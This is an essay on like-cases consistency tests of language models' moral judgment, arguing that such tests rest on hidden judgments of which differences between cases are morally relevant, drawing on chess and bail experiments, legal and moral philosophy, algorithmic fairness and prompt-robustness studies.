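# Hidden judgments of relevant similarity in consistency tests of AI morality

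## What a like-cases test is and why it is called neutral

A like-cases test checks an AI system's moral judgment without a list of right answers. The tester writes two versions of a moral case that differ in one respect, which should make no moral difference, and gives both to the same model. If the verdict changes, the tester counts an error. Researchers mostly run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because millions of people now ask them moral questions and there is no agreed answer key for marking the replies. The tests rest on the old maxim of treating like cases alike. But somebody must first decide that the two cases are alike, and whether the tests are as neutral as they look depends on that decision.

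A man tells his wife that he is working late when he is out drinking with friends. In one version he lies on a Monday, in the other on a Tuesday, and the wording is otherwise identical. The tester asks whether he did wrong, and the model answers yes for Monday and no for Tuesday. This change of verdict is a *flip*, and it is clearly a mistake, whatever one thinks about lying to spouses. The weekday example comes from UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in an article on a plan for testing moral competence that the philosopher Joshua May drew up with researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities. The article also describes a lie that keeps a surprise party secret, which people usually excuse. If the tester replaces the drinking with the party, the verdict may well change, and it would be more worrying if a model's verdict never did.

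A model's *consistency score* is the share of pairs on which it gives both cases the same verdict. If it gives different verdicts on 30 of 200 pairs, it scores 170 out of 200, or 85%. A model that answered "wrong" to every question would therefore score 100%. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar problem with their own test. It compares the moral considerations that a model lists instead of its verdicts, so generic boilerplate would look perfectly stable. They treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity.

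A *test pair* is two versions of a moral case that differ in one chosen respect and are given to the same model. Every pair rests on a *relevance judgment*, the decision that a given difference should, or should not, be able to change the moral verdict. A tester's *relevance list* is the full set of differences that the tester treats as morally relevant; all others count as irrelevant. Testers seldom write this list down. A tester whose pairs differ only in the weekday reveals just that weekdays are not on it.

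### What makes a changed answer a mistake

The general scheme behind such tests has nothing to do with morality. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, were after a way to find mistakes in models that outperform every human at some task, so that no human can say what the right answer was. Their solution is to look at several answers together. Call the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and call the model f. The tester needs a relation P between inputs that a person can verify, and a relation Q that must hold between the *true* answers whenever P holds between the inputs. Nobody has to know the true answers. The tester only checks whether the model's own answers stand in relation Q:

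P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If P holds and Q fails, the model's answers cannot all be true. At least one is wrong, though the test does not show which. Suppose a forecasting model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a 30% chance of getting through the group stage. No team wins the tournament without getting through its group, so the second number has to be at least as large as the first, and one can reject the pair of forecasts without knowing anything about football. (Chance variation is a nuisance here, since a language model may answer the same question differently on a second asking. Fluri and his co-authors put identical forecasting questions to their models four times over and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies between paraphrases.)

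A like-cases test of morality depends heavily on the inference that if two cases differ only in a morally irrelevant respect, the verdicts on them should be the same.

In chess, the inference from like cases to like verdicts is safe. If the two armies are swapped, so that White has Black's pieces on the mirrored squares and Black has White's, and the turn is switched too, the player to move faces the same problem in the other colour. Every legal move in the original position, and every reply after it, has exactly one counterpart in the mirrored position, until the game ends in mate or a draw. The two positions must therefore be worth the same to the player whose turn it is. An amateur can verify this without knowing who is winning.

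Fluri and colleagues tried a like-cases test on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program far stronger than any human, which rates positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). Over 400,000 positions, the two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.25 in about 0.01%. Differences were more common when the board was rotated or reflected. Among 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Gaps above 0.5 are rare, but a gap that large means at least one of the two ratings is badly wrong.

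The researchers could rotate the board only in positions without pawns or castling. Pawns move in one direction, so rotating a board with pawns on it produces a different game. The rules of chess fully determine which differences between positions are relevant, including when orientation matters, so the tester only has to consult them.

Software engineers have used the same scheme since 1998 under the name *metamorphic testing*. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example of a program that squares numbers. It should return the same result for a number and its negative, and a tester can check this without knowing the square. The method saves labour because a tester can apply one such relation to millions of inputs without labelling any of them. In ordinary language, though, a violation is weaker evidence of an error. Terragni's group collected 191 relations from the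 research literature (for instance, that a paraphrase of the input should leave the output unchanged), implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The group checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that only around 62% were real errors. Some paraphrases had changed the meaning, and sometimes the two outputs differed but were both acceptable.

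So more than a third of those alarms were false, even on tasks like sentiment analysis and question answering, where a person can usually look at the pair and say what went wrong. To judge whether a flip on a disputed moral case is a false alarm, a person first has to settle a moral question.

### The bail experiment

Fluri and colleagues also applied their scheme to the law, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now long out of date. They started from the records of 1,560 suspects, which ProPublica journalists had gathered while investigating COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict re-offending. For each suspect they made ten altered versions, five with a heavier record and five with a lighter one, by changing one or two of four things: the current charge and the numbers of prior crimes, juvenile misdemeanours and juvenile felonies. They left age and sex unchanged.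 Then they asked the model whether the person should get bail.

Here P is that the second record is worse than the first, and Q is that the second suspect does not get a more favourable decision. With the model's randomness set to zero, the researchers found violations for 78 of the 1,560 suspects, or 5%. In their example, the model would release a suspect only if he had committed an additional crime.

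That figure counts a move from "no" to "undecided" as a violation, along with a move from "no" to "yes." There were ten outright reversals in 1,560, or about 0.6%. In three, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one, and in seven it went from yes to no. The researchers reply that in any real use of such a system, even one defendant who would be better off with more crimes on his record is unacceptable, and most people would probably agree.

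But what guarantees the arrow this time? There is no rulebook under which the two suspects are playing the same game. The researchers' answer is in a footnote. Earlier studies had asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and Fluri and his co-authors changed the question to bail because they were not certain of the link in the original version. It is conceivable, if unlikely, that past a certain number of crimes one more lowers the true probability of re-offending. Granting bail to the suspect with the worse record, on the other hand, struck them as "definitely unfair and illogical." They had swapped a factual link that they slightly doubted for a moral one that they did not doubt at all. (They ran the prediction version too, and found similar inconsistencies on the assumption that risk does rise with the record.)

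Calling a decision unfair is different from calling it illogical. Releasing the man with the longer record and holding the man with the shorter one is a contradiction only if we add the premise that a worse record never counts in favour of release. One might look to the law for that premise. The suspects came from Broward County, Florida, and the Florida Senate's *Purpose of and criteria for bail determination* (2025) gives bail two purposes, to make sure that the defendant appears in court and to protect the community from danger. It requires judges to consider the offence, the weight of the evidence, family ties, employment, money and "any record of convictions," among many other factors.

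A legislature drew up this relevance list, but the list does not settle what is relevant to bail as fully as the rules of chess settle it for chess. It includes convictions without fixing how much each one weighs, and it lets the judge add "any other facts that the court considers relevant." The two purposes also revive the doubt that the researchers had tried to leave behind, because both are about the future. A defendant with three old convictions who never missed a hearing has a record of coming to court, so a judge who cares only about flight and danger might not hold the third conviction against him, while a judge who thinks that the record bears on what a person deserves would.

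None of this justifies GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions. The model had no information about missed hearings, and its three decisions to grant release on a worse record look like blunders on almost any view of bail. They are blunders, however, because of a premise the experimenters supplied about what fair bail decisions look like.

### Why the tests appeal where answers are disputed

The obvious alternative to a like-cases test is to compare a model's verdicts with the right ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 (75%) compared the model's judgments with some "ground truth," usually the opinions of paid online workers or of experts. Twenty-eight (41%) tested consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions, and some papers did both. Only ten tested whether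 the verdicts fell within the range that reasonable people accept.

The three authors, two of them philosophers, think that the majority is pursuing an unattainable goal. Outside extreme cases, they argue, reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They take this idea from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who called the condition reasonable pluralism. A researcher can still poll a crowd and treat the result as the truth, but different ways of combining the votes give different "truths", and she has no grounds for preferring one. Worse, a crowd's combined judgments can contradict one another even when each member's judgments are consistent. Suppose three people vote on whether a promise was binding, whether the man broke it, and whether he therefore did wrong. The first says yes to all three, the second thinks that the promise was binding but that he kept it,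 and the third thinks that he broke it but that it was never binding. By two votes to one, the group finds that the promise was binding, that he broke it, and that he did nothing wrong.

One proposal is to hold models to the standard of reasonableness that people in a pluralistic society expect of each other. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, makes understandable mistakes, and is "consistent over morally similar situations." A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, will never agree on a list of correct verdicts, but both will object to a model that condemns a lie one day and excuses the same lie the next. Consistency therefore looks like the part of morality that researchers can test without first settling which moral theory is right.

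The idea predates the survey. *SaGE* (2024), which introduced an early measure of moral consistency, describes consistency as often considered "the hallmark of ethics" and separates it from accuracy. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) has a narrower target. The experimenters have a model keep to one ethical stance and check whether its judgments stay steady across slightly varied scenarios. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests consistency by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the order of presentation is reversed, which requires no human or AI judge. It tests validity by checking whether the model picks the right moral for a fable.

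Doing without a judge also matters for practical reasons. Kilov and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the survey, point out that human ratings are expensive and that chatbots now produce a growing share of online survey answers. Using a second model as the judge would require first knowing that it has the capacity being tested, and they compare this approach to having students mark each other's homework.

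Their own test relies on someone's judgment when the stories are altered rather than when the answers are scored. They had a language model write 1,000 short moral stories, then added material that was meant to be irrelevant and compared the moral considerations that eight models listed before and after. The comparison was a mechanical similarity score between two texts, so nobody judged whether any list was good. All eight models stayed well above the threshold for unrelated stories. For one set of pairs, the researchers had GPT-5.4 insert morally irrelevant details, then further details that might matter morally in other circumstances but supposedly did not in these. Two experts examined a sample and, by the thirtieth story, agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. This check is sensible, but it is also a relevance judgment by two people, and the result depends on it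 because the test measures stability only "under changes that should not matter morally."

Similarly, the word "morally" in the survey's phrase presupposes a judgment about which differences between situations count. Any two situations are similar in countless ways, and the maxim about like cases does not specify which differences are morally relevant.

Moral cases raise a complication that the chess example does not show. Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it, so a broken relation proves that at least one answer is false. According to the survey, hard moral cases do not generally have one correct verdict that a tester could use. If reasonable people can answer either yes or no to a case, then a model that says yes to one version and no to the other has given two reasonable verdicts, and the flip no longer shows that either is wrong. It can still show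 a fault in how the model reached them, namely that something that should have had no influence changed the verdict. Whether it should have had no influence is the relevance judgment. So where morality is most disputed, and the tests are most attractive, they depend more on that judgment than they do in chess.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

The most explicit claim to neutrality comes from *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group with several academic co-authors. The researchers varied things like the order of arguments in simulated conversations about moral dilemmas, and they describe their analysis as "intentionally values-agnostic." By this they mean that they don't judge whether a model's verdict is correct, only whether it stays the same across variations of one dilemma, so they can compare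 models whatever values each starts with. They suggest that a model that contradicts itself in this way is like one that adds 3 and 1 and gets 4, then adds 1 and 3 and gets 5.

The description is accurate in that sense. But "neutral" can mean at least three things here, and it is easy to read more into the description than they mean by it.

*Answer-key neutrality* means that the test does not specify which verdict on a case is correct. The weekday test is neutral in this sense because a model gets the same score whether it condemns the lie both times or excuses it both times. Tennant and her co-authors claim this kind of neutrality, which lets people who disagree about the cases use the tests.

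*Premise neutrality* means that the test rests on no moral premise. The weekday test lacks it, because "the day of the week has no bearing on whether this lie was wrong" is a moral claim. The claim is easy to miss until the case changes. Suppose an employer orders an observant Jewish employee to stay at work until nine in the evening. On a Friday this runs into the sabbath, so a model that judges the employer more harshly for Friday than for Thursday has made no mistake. A tester who had assumed that weekdays are never relevant would mark the difference as a flip. The comparison with arithmetic omits this judgment of relevance. The order of addition makes no difference because of a law of arithmetic, whereas Tennant and colleagues have to argue, as they do, that their variations are morally irrelevant.

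*Theory neutrality* is the more modest claim that the test rests on no moral premise that conflicts with a serious moral theory. The original weekday test passes, because no theory that anyone defends makes Monday's lies about drinking worse than Tuesday's. The bail test comes close, with the reservation about judges who look only to future risk. A test would fail if it counted it as an error to blame a man more for neglecting his own daughter than for neglecting a stranger's, since many moral philosophers hold that parents have special obligations to their children. That test would still be neutral about the answer key, because it would require the two judgments to match without specifying how harsh they should be.

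Nobody seriously disputes that like-cases tests can do without an answer key. The dispute is about premise neutrality and theory neutrality, and much more is at stake in the second. A tester who admits to relying on a moral premise concedes very little if everybody shares it, but if a serious theory rejects it, the meaning of the score changes. Suppose that in 40 of the 200 pairs, the cases differ in a way that one theory counts as decisive and the tester does not. A model that followed this theory consistently would flip on all 40 and score 80%. A model that flipped on 40 pairs for no reason would also score 80%, so the score can't distinguish the two.

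## Why "treat like cases alike" does not say which cases are alike

Aristotle recognized that the maxim is incomplete. In the *Politics* he writes that justice is equality, but only for equals, and asks what people have to be equal in. He argues that if a city has a few good flutes to give out, they should go to the best players rather than to people from the best families, because good birth does not help anyone play. The answer is easy for flutes because everybody knows what a flute is for, but it is harder for political office. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle reports that everyone wants shares to go by merit but that people disagree about what merit is. Democrats take it to be free birth, oligarchs wealth or good family, and supporters of aristocracy excellence. Each party can apply its own standard consistently, and so treat like cases alike, but they will still give power to different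 people.

In *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Henry Sidgwick looked for moral principles that are self-evident and still have some content. He warned against "sham-axioms," which seem certain only because they are tautologies. "Give everyone his own" is an example, because a person's own turns out to mean whatever he ought to have. Sidgwick did accept the principle that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. There must be a difference in their natures or circumstances that gives a "reasonable ground" for the difference in treatment.

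Sidgwick's principle rules out "I am me and you are you" as a reasonable ground for treating two people differently, but it leaves open which grounds are reasonable. Sidgwick admitted that it does not give complete guidance. He thought it puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats another person in a way he would complain about if it were done to him.

The best-known statement of the problem is in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Any group of people resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, so "Treat like cases alike" remains, in Hart's words, "an empty form" until somebody settles which similarities and differences matter. The law on homicide should treat red-haired murderers like any others, but it should not treat the sane and the insane alike. Hart draws a comparison with the word "tall." A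 tall child may be no taller than a short man, because the standard depends on the kind of thing being measured. Justice is more complicated, he adds, because people can dispute the standard even for a single kind of case.

Hart's chapter also helps explain why the gap is easy to overlook. A judge applying a statute can tell which cases are alike because the statute supplies the standard. Hart allows that courts can justly administer an unjust law, such as one that keeps Black people out of public parks, in the narrow sense that they convict only people who broke it, and only after a fair trial. When someone criticises the law itself, the statute no longer helps, and people with different moral outlooks may disagree irreconcilably about which likenesses count. An agreed purpose sometimes settles the matter. If a law exists to relieve poverty, for example, need is plainly relevant. But a test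 of moral judgment in general has no statute to supply the standard, and people who disagree about morality are unlikely to agree on what moral verdicts are for.

### Westen and his critics

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the American law professor Peter Westen went further, arguing that "treat like cases alike" means nothing without outside values, and that once we have those values, we no longer need the maxim.

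Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982) sets out the steps of Westen's argument. "Alike" must mean morally alike in a particular respect. If it meant alike in every respect, the maxim would apply to nobody, because no two people are identical. If it meant alike in some respect, everyone would have to get the same treatment, because any two people have something in common. Nobody can discover moral likeness just by looking, so judging it requires a rule about who should get what, and anyone who has such a rule can simply apply it. If all citizens may vote, then Ann and Ben may each vote because they are citizens, and comparing them adds nothing. Westen thought that talk of equality also led people into mistakes, and he wanted it "banished from moral and legal discourse."

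The first half of this argument applies directly to like-cases tests, but the second half applies at most partly. Comparing cases would be pointless if a tester had a complete set of rules about right and wrong, since the tester could check each verdict directly. But people often know that a difference is irrelevant without knowing which verdict is right. For example, someone can be sure that the day of the week has no bearing on whether a lie was wrong, yet have no idea whether it was. So a comparison can reveal a mistake that the tester's other moral beliefs would not, provided the tester is right that the difference is irrelevant.

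Westen's critics tried to show that the maxim has some force of its own. Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* (1983) argues that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality by itself is not enough. In Chemerinsky's view, equality is still necessary because no other concept implies that treating people differently matters at all. This is close to Sidgwick's burden of proof, which requires anyone who treats two people differently to give a reason.

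The maxim "treat like cases alike" gives little help when it is unclear whether the cases are alike. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron 1991), a review of Westen's later book on equality, gives the example of a parent who finds the playroom wrecked. Three of the four children are clearly guilty, and the evidence about the fourth points both ways. Under a presumption of equality, the parent would send all four to bed without tea, but under a presumption of innocence, the parent would spare the fourth. The maxim supports neither presumption, because the parent doesn't know whether the fourth child's case is like the others. A tester who is unsure whether a difference between two cases matters is in the same position. A policy of counting a changed verdict as an error until someone shows otherwise therefore needs its own defence.

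The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt also answered Westen in 1983, with a cleverer case. Identical twins with the same background each commit a burglary, and they are equally to blame. The first twin gets probation. The judge who sentences the second thinks prison was the right punishment for both. Greenawalt argues that this judge now has a reason to choose probation, even though he considers it the wrong sentence, because the other twin got it. That reason cannot come from the judge's own view of burglary, which favors prison. Peters (1997) agrees with Westen that the traditional maxim, "equals are entitled to equal treatment", is a tautology. But he distinguishes it from the principle that one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat someone in the same position the same way, which he says is not a tautology.

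If Greenawalt is right, the maxim is not quite empty, but it still doesn't do what a tester needs. The judge has this reason only because he already accepts that the twins are relevantly alike, and it would be much weaker if he learned that the second twin had planned both burglaries. The reason also seems to come from the grievance of a man who sits in prison while his equally guilty brother goes home. When a tester puts two invented stories to a model in separate conversations, a difference between the verdicts wrongs no one, and the first verdict sets no precedent for the second.

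Waldron grants Westen's point about the maxim, but he thinks a deeper idea of equality, that everyone's interests deserve equal concern, can help decide which differences count. In his example, Israel issued gas masks during the 1991 Gulf War to its citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, on the ground that there were not enough for everyone. A government in that position could give priority to citizens, to rescue workers, or to the people most vulnerable in an attack. Waldron argues that equal concern excludes the first policy because it offers non-citizens nothing. Favouring rescue workers at least helps the people who go without masks, because someone will be there to treat them. Favouring the most vulnerable makes people's risks more equal. Those without a sealed room might face a 50% chance of harm, against 10% for their neighbours, and a mask would close most of that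 gap. Waldron concedes that equal concern does not settle the choice between these two policies.

So a principle of equality can supply part of a relevance list, but only because it has moral content, and a tester who relies on it gives up premise neutrality. The test may keep its theory neutrality if every serious theory accepts equal concern in some form, though people who accept it can still disagree about what it implies. A person who believes in special duties to fellow citizens, for example, might accept the principle and still reject Waldron's verdict on the masks.

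Burton's own objection to Westen is that rules have the same problem as equality, because applying a rule also requires judging which cases are alike. The United States Constitution protects "the freedom of speech," but hanging the Governor in effigy involves no spoken words. To decide whether the act is protected, a court has to judge whether it is more like a speech against the Governor or more like an attack on him. Writing down the relevance list would therefore help a tester, but it would not remove the need for such judgments. If the list includes "whether he broke a promise," somebody still has to decide whether a nod across the table was a promise.

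Whether two cases are alike also depends on how finely one measures them. Waldron mentions two objects that weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a laboratory balance and one pound each on a grocer's scale. Whether they are equal in weight depends on what one wants to know. People who think that every adult should have one vote often say that adults are equal in rationality. They mean that a crude measure of rationality is the right one for this purpose, not that everyone would get the same score on an IQ test. Similarly, two testers may agree that the seriousness of an injury is relevant but disagree about whether a broken wrist is like a broken arm.

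### How far universalizing goes

Philosophers have tried to make consistency a stronger requirement, which they call *universalizability*. In Waldron's definition, a moral judgment is universalizable if the person who makes it is prepared to make the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, and has not picked the standard of similarity to suit the conclusion. His example is the only redhead at a party, who announces that redheads should always get a double helping of cake. The rule is general, but he would probably drop it at a party where everyone else had red hair.

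The idea owes most to the philosopher R. M. Hare. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that anyone who calls an act wrong is committed to calling every act with the same universal properties wrong. Universal properties are those one can describe without naming a particular person, place or time. Hare took this to be a point of logic. Someone who condemns one act and excuses another, while insisting that the two have exactly the same properties, has misused the word "wrong," much as someone would misuse "red" by applying it to only one of two objects of the same colour.

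J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), distinguished three stages of universalizing, each more demanding than the one before. At the first stage, we ignore *numerical* differences, the bare fact that one person is not another. This rules out principles that contain proper names or words like "me," but little else. A rich man who wants harsh punishment for people who steal food can pass this test, since "people who steal food" names nobody in particular, and so can the redhead, if he is sincere.

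In Mackie's middle stage, a person puts himself in the other person's place. The rich man has to imagine himself hungry and penniless, with the abilities and social position of the person he would punish, and ask whether he could still accept the rule. In the most demanding stage, he must also take on other people's tastes, values and ideals, and look for principles acceptable from all these points of view together. This comes close to weighing everybody's preferences as a utilitarian would.

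We add moral content when we move beyond numerical differences. Suppose the rich man replies that what he would want if he were hungry has no bearing on what thieves deserve. He may be callous, but he has not contradicted himself. Hare admitted that a fanatic might hold to a principle even while imagining himself as its victim. The most demanding stage assumes still more, because a person who thinks that some ideals are wrong will see no reason to give them weight. Mackie doubted that the logic of moral language could require this stage.

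Logic alone can justify very few test pairs. The two versions must differ only in who a person is, with every quality and relationship the same. Replacing one name with another can change more than that, because "Peter" and "Fatima" suggest different things about the people who bear them. If a pair varies anything else, the tester needs a moral reason for treating the difference as irrelevant.

### Eight cases and two models

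The difficulty has a simple formal core. Take *n* different cases and let *v* be the verdicts, so that *v*(*c*) is either "permissible" or "wrong" for each case *c*. Let *R* be the relevance list. The verdicts are consistent, relative to *R*, if the following holds for every two cases *c* and *d*:

if *c* and *d* agree on every feature in *R*, then *v*(*c*) = *v*(*d*)

A list of relevant features sorts the cases into groups whose members share all of those features. Every case in a group must receive the same verdict, but each group can receive either verdict, so *k* groups allow 2^*k* consistent patterns. If every difference may count, each case forms its own group, because any two distinct cases differ somehow, if only in a word or a date. With *n* cases, all 2^*n* possible patterns are then consistent, and no model can fail the test.

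Nobody believes that every difference between cases is morally relevant. If a model excused theft only when the victim wore green socks, we would not look for a theory that explains the distinction. We would reject it because we believe, very safely, that the color of a victim's socks has no bearing on whether theft is wrong. This is a moral belief, and logic alone no more rules out sock color as a relevant difference than it rules out intentions.

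Only an exact repeat avoids the need to judge which differences are relevant. If the tester gives a model the same prompt twice, word for word and with nothing else in the conversation, the cases don't differ in any way that could matter. A changed verdict then shows that chance played a part. That is useful to know, but the test can't show anything else. A model could pass every time while drawing an arbitrary distinction, such as condemning every theft from a man in green socks and excusing all other thefts.

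Eight short stories about a harm illustrate how much depends on the relevance list. In each, the agent either does the harm or allows it, the victim is near or far away, and the victim is named or unnamed. The stories cover every combination of these three features, so 12 pairs differ in exactly one feature, four pairs for each feature.

Model A answers "permissible" in the two cases where the agent allows harm to someone far away, and "wrong" in the other six. Whether the story names the victim does not change A's answer. Model B answers "permissible" only in the one case where the agent allows harm to someone who is both far away and unnamed.

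A tester who thinks none of the three features matters will score all 12 pairs. Model A flips on the two pairs that move its permissible cases from far to near and the two that change allowing into doing, so it scores 8 out of 12. Model B has one permissible case, which belongs to three pairs, so it flips on three and scores 9 out of 12. A tester who thinks only naming is irrelevant will score just the four pairs that differ in the name. Model A then scores 4 out of 4. Model B flips on the pair about allowing harm to a distant victim and scores 3 out of 4, so the ranking reverses even though neither model's answers have changed.

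Seven relevance lists leave out at least one of these features. The last column shows how many of the 256 verdict patterns would earn a perfect score.

| Features treated as irrelevant | Pairs scored | Model A | Model B | Patterns with no flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing or allowing, distance, naming | 12 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Doing or allowing, distance | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Doing or allowing, naming | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
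| Distance, naming | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Doing or allowing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Distance | 4 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Naming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

Model B wins on four lists, the models tie on two, and Model A wins on one. This tally does not show that B is probably the better model, because that inference would treat the seven lists as equally plausible. Moral theories disagree about whether acting or distance matters morally, and counting lists will not settle that disagreement.

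In the top row, where all three features are irrelevant, Model B scores higher than Model A even though B is sensitive to all three features and A to only two. B scores higher because it outputs "permissible" less often, which leaves fewer pairs on which its answer can flip. So even a tester with the correct relevance list should not read the score as a count of the irrelevant considerations that affect a model's answers.

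Model B's flip on naming may come from the view that a known individual has a stronger claim on us than an anonymous one, which some philosophers defend. It may also come from a habit picked up from stories in which the characters who matter have names. With people, we can often tell which by asking for reasons and then trying a new case, as with the redhead and the cake. A tester could try that with a model too, but would need more than the original 12 pairs.

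### The same gap in algorithmic fairness

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they tried to define fairness for programs that grant loans or sort job applications. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), proposed what researchers now call *individual fairness*: a program should treat similar people similarly. They turned the maxim into an inequality:

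*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are two people, and *M* is the program, which gives each of them a probability of each outcome. *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and *d* measures how different the two people are for the decision being made. Suppose a bank uses such a program and *d* is 0.1 for two applicants. On the usual measure, their chances of a loan may then differ by at most 10 percentage points. If one has a 60% chance and the other 45%, the program violates the condition.

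What the condition requires depends on *d*, the distance between two applicants, and the mathematics doesn't determine what that distance should be. If one applicant has worked without a break and the other took three years off to care for a child, *d* could be 0.1, 0.4 or 0. If *d* is 1 for every two people, no program can violate the condition, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Any difference between applicants may then count. If *d* is 0 for every two people, no difference counts and all applicants must have the same chance.

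Dwork and her co-authors openly take the measure of similarity as given. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. This makes their scheme more transparent than most like-cases tests, where readers have to infer from the pairs of cases which features count as relevant.

The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *What's Fair About Individual Fairness?* (2021), argues that similar treatment cannot define fairness. It is not sufficient, because a program can treat everyone alike and treat them all badly. Waldron's review repeats an older example from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler treats everyone equally but unjustly. Fleisher also warns that if programmers learn the measure of similarity from human judges, it may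 include the judges' hidden biases.

Fleisher's most important objection here is that constructing the measure of similarity requires moral judgments. To know that two applicants should count as similar, one must already know a good deal about what would be fair to them. Westen made the same argument thirty-nine years earlier, but Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among several, which seems more sensible than banishing the idea. A bank that has good reason to think a career break does not predict repayment can use the inequality to check whether its program penalises applicants for one.

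Fleisher's remaining objection is that for many tasks no suitable measure of similarity exists. People can differ in several relevant ways at once, and there may be no common scale for combining those differences, such as one candidate's greater experience and another's better references. Like-cases tests mostly avoid this problem by changing one feature at a time. The tester only has to judge that this one difference should not matter, which is much easier than judging how different two cases are.

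## Changes of wording, order and narrator

Judging whether two cases are relevantly similar should be easiest when the tester changes only how a case is presented and not its events. Calling the two options of a dilemma "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" doesn't change who gets hurt, and no moral theory treats labels as relevant. But presentation also includes which reason comes first, who tells the story and what the person asking already thinks, and some of these are much harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

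### Labels, layout and stray details

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reused dilemmas from an earlier study in a different format. In these dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can drive on and kill one group of people or swerve and kill another, and the model has to say which outcome is better. The earlier study had concluded that language models share many human preferences, such as saving more lives.

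Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, changed its answer on 19.8% of the dilemmas when "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2". Three smaller models changed theirs on 36% to 53%. The weakest of them, Llama 2 7B, chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a usable answer. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

Some of these flips must be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness. But another format change, putting two vertical bars between the instructions and the dilemma, changed 10.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so chance can hardly explain more than about half of the 19.8%.

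Oh and Demberg also gave the models easy cases, in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% of the time with the letters. It could evidently understand the question, and the labels affected its answers mostly when neither option was clearly better.

A person who thinks two outcomes are equally bad, and has to pick one, might toss a coin. Always picking "(B)" is morally no worse than that, but the picks can mislead somebody who reads them as moral preferences. Oh and Demberg found that in the earlier study's dilemmas, the option that spared the old over the young was labelled "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour the old.

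So testers can safely treat labels as irrelevant, although a model that flips its answer when the labels change may be indifferent between the cases. Testers can still make mistakes with wording, however. In the question of which case was better, one of Oh and Demberg's supposedly trivial variants replaced "for autonomous driving" with "for you." That could be a request for the model's opinion or a question about its interests, and neither is obviously the same as asking what is better for autonomous driving.

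*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute they were in and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. One language model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or declined to give a verdict. They made 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts.

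Three of the rewrites were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the location, or added a trivial detail, such as that the day had been unusually warm. These edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. To find out how much of that was noise, the researchers gave each model every unaltered post three times. On average, a model's three verdicts were not all the same for 8.3% of posts, and the researchers concluded that the surface edits had little effect beyond chance variation.

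That conclusion is slightly too generous, because the two percentages measure different things. Suppose a model blames the narrator in two runs and his sister in the third. The post counts towards the 8.3% noise figure, although only one of its three verdicts differs from the other two. A flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority of the three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, one more run on the same text would differ from that majority roughly 3% to 5.5% of the time, which is between a third and two-thirds of the noise figure. Surface edits therefore probably do have an effect of a few percentage points. Some of that effect may be legitimate, since a removed sentence can contain something that matters. Two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts agreed that every one preserved the core conflict, but only 94% passed all of their checks.

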